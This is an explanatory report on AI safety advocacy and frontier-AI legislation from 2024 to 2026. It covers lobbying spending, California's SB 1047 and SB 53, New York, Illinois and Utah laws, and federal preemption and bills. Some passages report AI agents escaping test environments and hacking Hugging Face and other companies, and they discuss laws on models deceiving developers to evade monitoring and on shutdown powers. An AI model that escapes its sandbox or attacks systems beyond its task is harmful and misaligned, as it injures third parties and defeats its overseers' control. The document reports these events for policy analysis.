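By spring 2025, Green-Lowe's group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. According to Legis1, it had reported $483,720 in lobbying spending since December 2023, or about $1,200 a meeting. That is cheap, but Green-Lowe admits that offices will grant even unwelcome groups a meeting or two. He cites repeat invitations from senior staff as better evidence that Congress took his group seriously.

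His most important claim is that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their AI bills. Some of the edits strengthened a safety office or protected its officials' financial independence. He doesn't name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on Congress passing very little legislation of any kind.

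The public record shows that the group endorsed about a dozen bills and that three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop checks on people who buy synthetic DNA. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary safety commitments, in language that Green-Lowe thought echoed the group's candidate questionnaire.

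All of this comes from a fundraising appeal by the man who ran the organisation, and some of it is too generous to the group. He credits the group with turning press coverage of AI safety from suspicion to "earnest support", but hostile articles about the movement's funding continued. He is also much less positive about Congress than about the group's influence there. He writes that Congress had spent much of two years on two non-binding reports on AI, and that the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared in them only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as poorly supported.

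In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models, to stop people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later Romney told Roll Call that Congress was unlikely to act that year because "we move as slow as molasses". He and his colleagues produced a bill in December 2024, but it didn't address the danger that a model might pursue its own aims, which was central to the Center for AI Policy's case.

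### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The immediate reason the Center for AI Policy shut down was a lack of money. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found new donors, because its usual funders had declined to continue, and it did not find them in time. When the group sent out its newsletter *AI Policy Weekly #77* in its "last normal week", the staff were finishing an estimate of what their model bill would cost the government and companies.

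Green-Lowe blamed funders who preferred research to advocacy. Former colleagues partly agreed, but also acknowledged mistakes inside the group. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, had supported the group more than once, so at least one large funder had been willing to pay for open lobbying.

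The group's position also made it hard to fund. It asked for more than Congress would consider, so it could not expect a success that donors could see. Green-Lowe described its purpose as having a plan and good contacts ready for when a disaster changed legislators' minds, but donors had no way to tell whether that preparation was working. As a 501(c)(4), the group also couldn't offer them a tax deduction. It chose to lobby Congress partly because federal law can override state law. Green-Lowe cited the pressure from California's members of Congress against SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, as a warning.

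### Lobbying totals up to late 2026

The AI safety groups that continued in Washington mostly asked for less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, has the largest lobbying budget. Legis1 places it between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of extinction, and puts its lobbying spending at $2.81 million, probably a total for several years. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* records that one of its lobbyists, Douglass Calidas, had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar is the Democratic sponsor of the DNA screening mandate that the group endorsed in 2026.

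According to Congress.wiki, the Future of Life Institute has used the law firm Dentons, with filings totalling about $450,000 up to March 2026. Encode, which began as a student movement, has used an outside firm and reported $90,000 in three filings, according to the same site. A U.S. Senate filing that includes defence among its subjects lists Encode as its own client from March 2025, so the $90,000 may leave out some of its spending.

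| Organisation | Disclosed federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million | Probably several years |
| Center for AI Policy | $483,720 | December 2023 to March 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 | Up to March 2026 |
| Encode | $90,000 | Three filings |
| Anthropic | About $5.7 million | January to September 2026 |
| Nvidia | $6.04 million | January to September 2026 |
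| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July to September 2026 |

Spending totals are harder to establish for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund after 2023 and for ControlAI, a group that started in Britain, though both may still have spent money.

The companies' lobbying has grown much faster than that of the nonprofits. Anthropic's spending rose from at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and to nearly $2 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en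 Washington* (2026). The three companies' total for that quarter was $5.79 million, while the four nonprofits in the table spent about $3.8 million over all the periods shown. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two companies use the disclosure law's.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he complained to the press that all the money was on the side of no regulation at all. Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 covered export controls and AI safety standards, and some AI safety groups want stricter rules on both. But companies don't have to say in their lobbying reports which side they took, and a company that supports safety standards in general can still press for weaker ones.

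The companies and the nonprofits also compete for attention with everyone else with an interest in AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of federal lobbyists whose work included AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all registered federal lobbyists.

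## State laws on catastrophic AI risk, 2024 to 2026

AI safety groups turned to the states partly because state legislatures can act faster than Congress. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in less than seven months in 2024, the same year Mitt Romney compared Congress to molasses. A state can also regulate any developer that offers its models there, and few developers would give up the California market or build a separate model for it. Most of the leading AI companies are also based in California. Federal lobbying totals leave out much of this state-level work.

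In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means bringing the idea to a legislator, helping to draft it and organising support. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024.

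### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Models had to meet both thresholds, so the bill would not have covered small developers as computing became cheaper. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million.

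The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. A developer's duties ran in this order:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check.
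2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
4. Every year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance.
5. It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

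The shutdown duty applied to training and to every copy of the model under the developer's control. It did not cover copies of an open model that other people had downloaded, but before publishing an open model, the developer still had to consider what others might do with it.

Duties also applied to operators of data centres with a cluster capable of 10^20 calculations a second, which could in theory train a covered model in about 12 days. These operators had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model and be able to cut off their access.

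The liability rules caused the most argument. The Attorney General could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum was $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a repeat, in addition to damages. A developer could not use contracts to pass the liability to its customers, and courts could disregard a corporate structure designed to avoid it.

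### Amendments, opponents and the veto

The March version of the bill was stricter. It would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August Wiener replaced the planned regulator with a nine-member board and removed perjury charges for false safety certifications. He also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

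The changes did not win over most of the industry. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said that the federal government should set rules on national security risks. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as its global hub. Developers of open models feared being held liable for what other people did with their models. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, among them Anna Eshoo, who a year earlier had proposed mandatory DNA screening to address a different catastrophic risk.

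The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Assembly would have needed 54 votes to override the veto, and the legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their training cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in risky settings, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

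The first objection is reasonable, but it is a reason to cover more models, which would have increased the burden that worried the bill's critics. It is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, adds a revenue test and also takes no account of where a model is used. It differs from the earlier bill in how much it requires of companies.

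### SB 53 and the working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a report on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener built his new bill around its recommendations. This let him answer the complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence, and made the new bill harder for Newsom to veto.

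Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour and civil society groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists what the sponsors gave up in the final weeks to reduce opposition:

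- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, cut to $1 million
- full coverage of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally

Even then, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and CalChamber wanted more amendments. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

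The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the danger, how they protect the model's weights, and how they handle risks from their own internal use. The state sets no standard for these practices, but a developer must follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework or makes a false statement about it can be fined up to $1 million. The law therefore makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

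Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under SB 1047, a theft would have counted as soon as it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. As an exception, SB 53 can require a report before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

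The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these incidents. These employees may report evidence of a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

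### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The original bill was closer to SB 1047. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original required safety protocols before release and annual reviews, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

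Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. It takes its definitions and most of its duties from California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

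New York kept a few stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and bills large developers for its running costs. California gave no agency such broad power. New York's department has regulated banks' cybersecurity for years, so the new office may be more active than the statute alone suggests. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

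| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those whose models take over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Those whose models take over 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety duties | Reasonable care, pre-release tests, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Same as SB 53 |
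| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who handle safety risks | No specific section |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent danger; damages as well | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
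| Enforcement | Attorney General, with a new state board approving rules | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office that can write rules |

### What the advocates gave up and gained

The most important provision missing from the two later laws is SB 1047's duty not to release a dangerous model. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a company followed its own protocol but still failed to take reasonable care. Under the later laws, a company complies even if the framework it discloses is weak, as long as it follows it. Victims of a disaster can still sue for ordinary negligence, but the later laws give them no new grounds to sue.

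The fines are also too small to deter a rich company on their own. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large. Smaller developers must also publish reports on their models and disclose incidents, but neither penalty clause applies to them. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could therefore avoid fines. SB 1047 would have covered such a company in full, because its criteria included the cost of training the model.

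SB 53 and the RAISE Act are tougher than SB 1047 in one respect. They penalize developers for missing documents and false statements even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's main penalty applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, so a developer that just failed to publish its protocol might have escaped a fine.

The later laws also cover loss of control, the danger that brought many existential-risk organisations into politics, in more detail. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which was missing from Romney's bill in Congress. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Without these summaries, outsiders would have no way to learn of a problem with a model that never reaches the public. A single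 incident counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is still a low threshold by the standards of the field.

It is harder to judge how much the laws changed company behaviour. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though some were reporting too little. In practice, the advocates gained a legal minimum that companies could not abandon when competition intensified, and a text that other states could copy. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. If the sponsors had insisted on liability, the bill might have been better, but it might also have met a second veto.

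### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin described this on X in October, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company's conversion into a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block it.

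Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private communications with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. He denied that Musk funded Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics during a debate over a bill it wanted to weaken. Encode objected to the demand and did not hand over the documents.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was fair to ask who was behind it. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said deputies often work as process servers. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones.

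NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas from OpenAI. One was the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had given $10 million in 2015. Another was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded records of its contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring.

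OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but it did not need a group's correspondence about a state safety bill to find out, and Kwon's explanation is much weaker on this point. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk. Whatever the motive, answering a broad subpoena is far more expensive for a small nonprofit than sending one is for a large company. But the demand did not stop SB 53, and making it public brought Encode more attention than the group had received for the bill.

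### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It copies most of the California and New York rules and adds an annual independent audit, a requirement Wiener had dropped ten months earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, no other state requires one. The auditor must know the field, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid based on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

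The Illinois law also protects whistleblowers, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and sets penalties of $1 million, rising to $3 million. A developer may follow a federal regime instead of the state's, but this satisfies the audit duty only if the federal rules require equivalent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard. This is a serious problem for a new profession, though the law gives auditors until 2028 to prepare.

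The audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and its model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release, which would bring back part of SB 1047.

OpenAI's support was a change from 2024. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told Illinois senators that the company still preferred federal rules but saw a role for the three states in developing "aligned frameworks". A company that already complies with California's law loses little when another state copies it, and matching laws spare it from having to follow different rules in different states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states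 have in effect set a national standard. The return of the audits also weakens an old argument for waiting, that a poor first law blocks a better one, because in this case a modest law in one state gave another state something to build on.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed a similar law in a conservative state. His bill, HB 286, used the usual thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children could use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have allowed whistleblowers to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The penalties matched those in New York.

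A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January 2026, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Republican leader of the state senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The memo gave no legal reason, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Days later the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, or put it on hold, and it never had a final vote.

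The bill never left the House. BillTrack50 lists it among the House bills not passed on 6 March, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said the memo had created enough confusion to doom it, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House had already circled (postponed) the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo, so legislators may have had doubts of their own. However, Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had told him that no changes would help, so the pressure could have started before the first delay. House Speaker Mike Schultz said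 he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill.

Fiefia presented the bill mainly as a way to protect children. In the floor debate he described a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and said the company had ignored its own safety protocols in a rush to release the product. This gave voters a reason to care about the bill when a hypothetical pandemic or cyberattack might not have, and it brought in parents' groups that have little to do with existential risk. The White House opposed the bill anyway, but Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote. Many issues affect a primary, but defying the administration on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning.

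### Compliance so far

Of the four states' measures, only SB 53 was in force during 2026. No penalty under it seems to have become public by early December. In February, the Midas Project made the first well-known accusation, saying OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

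The dispute depended on the wording of a framework that OpenAI had written itself. Under SB 1047, the dispute could have been about whether the release was reasonably safe. Still, the Midas Project could allege a violation only because OpenAI had published a framework and had a legal duty to follow it.

Outsiders can check published documents in this way, but they cannot see the incident reports, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of these reports, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. By 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether 10^26 calculations is still the right threshold, the question on which Newsom based his veto.

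## Federal preemption and the AI safety bills in Congress, 2025 to December 2026

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most laws aimed at AI. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

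On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode had campaigned against it, but so had people with far more influence over Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to defend state laws, and so did 17 Republican governors. Child safety groups also opposed the moratorium.

The margin of the Senate vote makes the opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, but abandoned the deal because she thought it did too little to protect children and musicians. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Safety groups may have helped to hold the opposition together, but Blackburn's reasons had nothing to do with catastrophic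 risk, and the moratorium might well have failed without the groups' help.

Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence act, the same route by which the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in 2022. That also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). By late 2025 preemption had many determined opponents.

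### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump next tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the order also directed White House officials to recommend a federal law that would (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026).

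The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. As Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes them, states should not regulate how companies develop AI, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States also should not punish developers when other people use a model to break the law, but they could keep enforcing general laws that protect children.

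The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. His count of state activity is more reliable. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131. Most of them had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which made a broad preemption clause much more contentious than one limited to frontier models.

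### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House proposed a compromise between states' rights advocates and the industry in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sponsors the pandemic preparedness bill, had favoured more oversight of AI. For three years, their bill would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year by licensed private organisations.

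ARI began advertising in Massachusetts before the draft came out, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed preemption.

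Safety groups were again part of a much larger opposition. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejecting any attempt to limit what states can do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the opponents, and two software industry associations among the supporters. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports.

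Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier AI, but that its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. He supported the federal half mainly because the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, and it cannot build the expertise in a few months. The draft would also have let a federal agency write detailed rules for auditors. Illinois's law gives the state no such power, so auditors there, whom the developers choose and pay, could compete to cause their clients the least trouble. California's law has a similar weakness, since xAI could comply with a cursory safety framework.

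Because the phrase "specifically regulating" had never appeared in a preemption law, nobody could predict how many state laws a court would strike down. Bullock wrote that most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft, or stayed neutral, if it had clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. Carson objected more broadly, because he wanted states to stay free to deal with unforeseen harms.

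### The July hacking disclosures

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which required no new law, to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after a report that people could get round one model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

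A more alarming event followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some safeguards deliberately left off. An agent running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from the test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agent had done it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases.

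Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that OpenAI's system had done what it was told to do. He is partly right, because the developers had asked the models to find ways into computer systems, which makes the incidents poor evidence that the models had aims of their own. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and a developer that cannot keep a model inside a test has a control problem whatever the model's aims.

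Members of Congress introduced three AI safety bills within two days of OpenAI's admission, but the bills had already been close to ready. Obernolte and Trahan had spent seven weeks revising their draft, and Senator Mark Warner introduced his bill on the same day as the admission. The incident gave the bills a more receptive audience. The Center for AI Policy, which had run out of money a year earlier, had hoped to be prepared for roughly this kind of opportunity.

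Lieu changed his position the most. In 2024 he had seen no case for immediate legislation, but he now proposed giving the government the power to shut down the most advanced models.

More than 1,100 researchers and executives from the leading laboratories signed a petition calling for international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A group of watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

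### Four bills

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee; sponsors revising the text |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to shut models down; the government can order them to use it | Before the House Homeland Security Committee |
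| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | Testing before release; voluntary incident reports | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July; not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on the most advanced systems | Unveiled in September; not passed |

Warner's bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before developers deploy them. Its incident reporting is voluntary, so it is weaker on that point than the California law already in force. Safety groups commented publicly on Warner's bill less than on the two House bills.

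### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act carries over the safety provisions of the June draft. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in the state laws. A developer's duties increase with its size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Added duties |
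|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire an independent auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether safety measures are good enough |

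The spending test covers some laboratories that the state laws miss because they have rich investors but modest sales, though a laboratory with no product would still be exempt. The federal minimums also matter because California sets none.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

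Licensed verifiers have access to unredacted records and judge whether a company's framework is adequate, while the yearly auditors check only whether the company follows it. After each assessment, the developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has a week to judge that answer. The Under Secretary can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, which gives verifiers a reason to be strict with the companies that hire them. But people harmed in a disaster can sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

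The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and a verifier values each life at a conservative $7 million. The death of every American would then cost about $2.3 quadrillion, so the model would fail if the chance of that exceeded about 1 in 115,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

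If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal requires a fresh finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The developer can challenge the order in an expedited hearing and then in court.

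This would be the government's only legal way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would bind even the president and make it harder to repeat the June 2026 export controls on that ground. It would therefore protect companies from improvised orders as well as the public from dangerous models.

### Section 9(b) and the move to a floor

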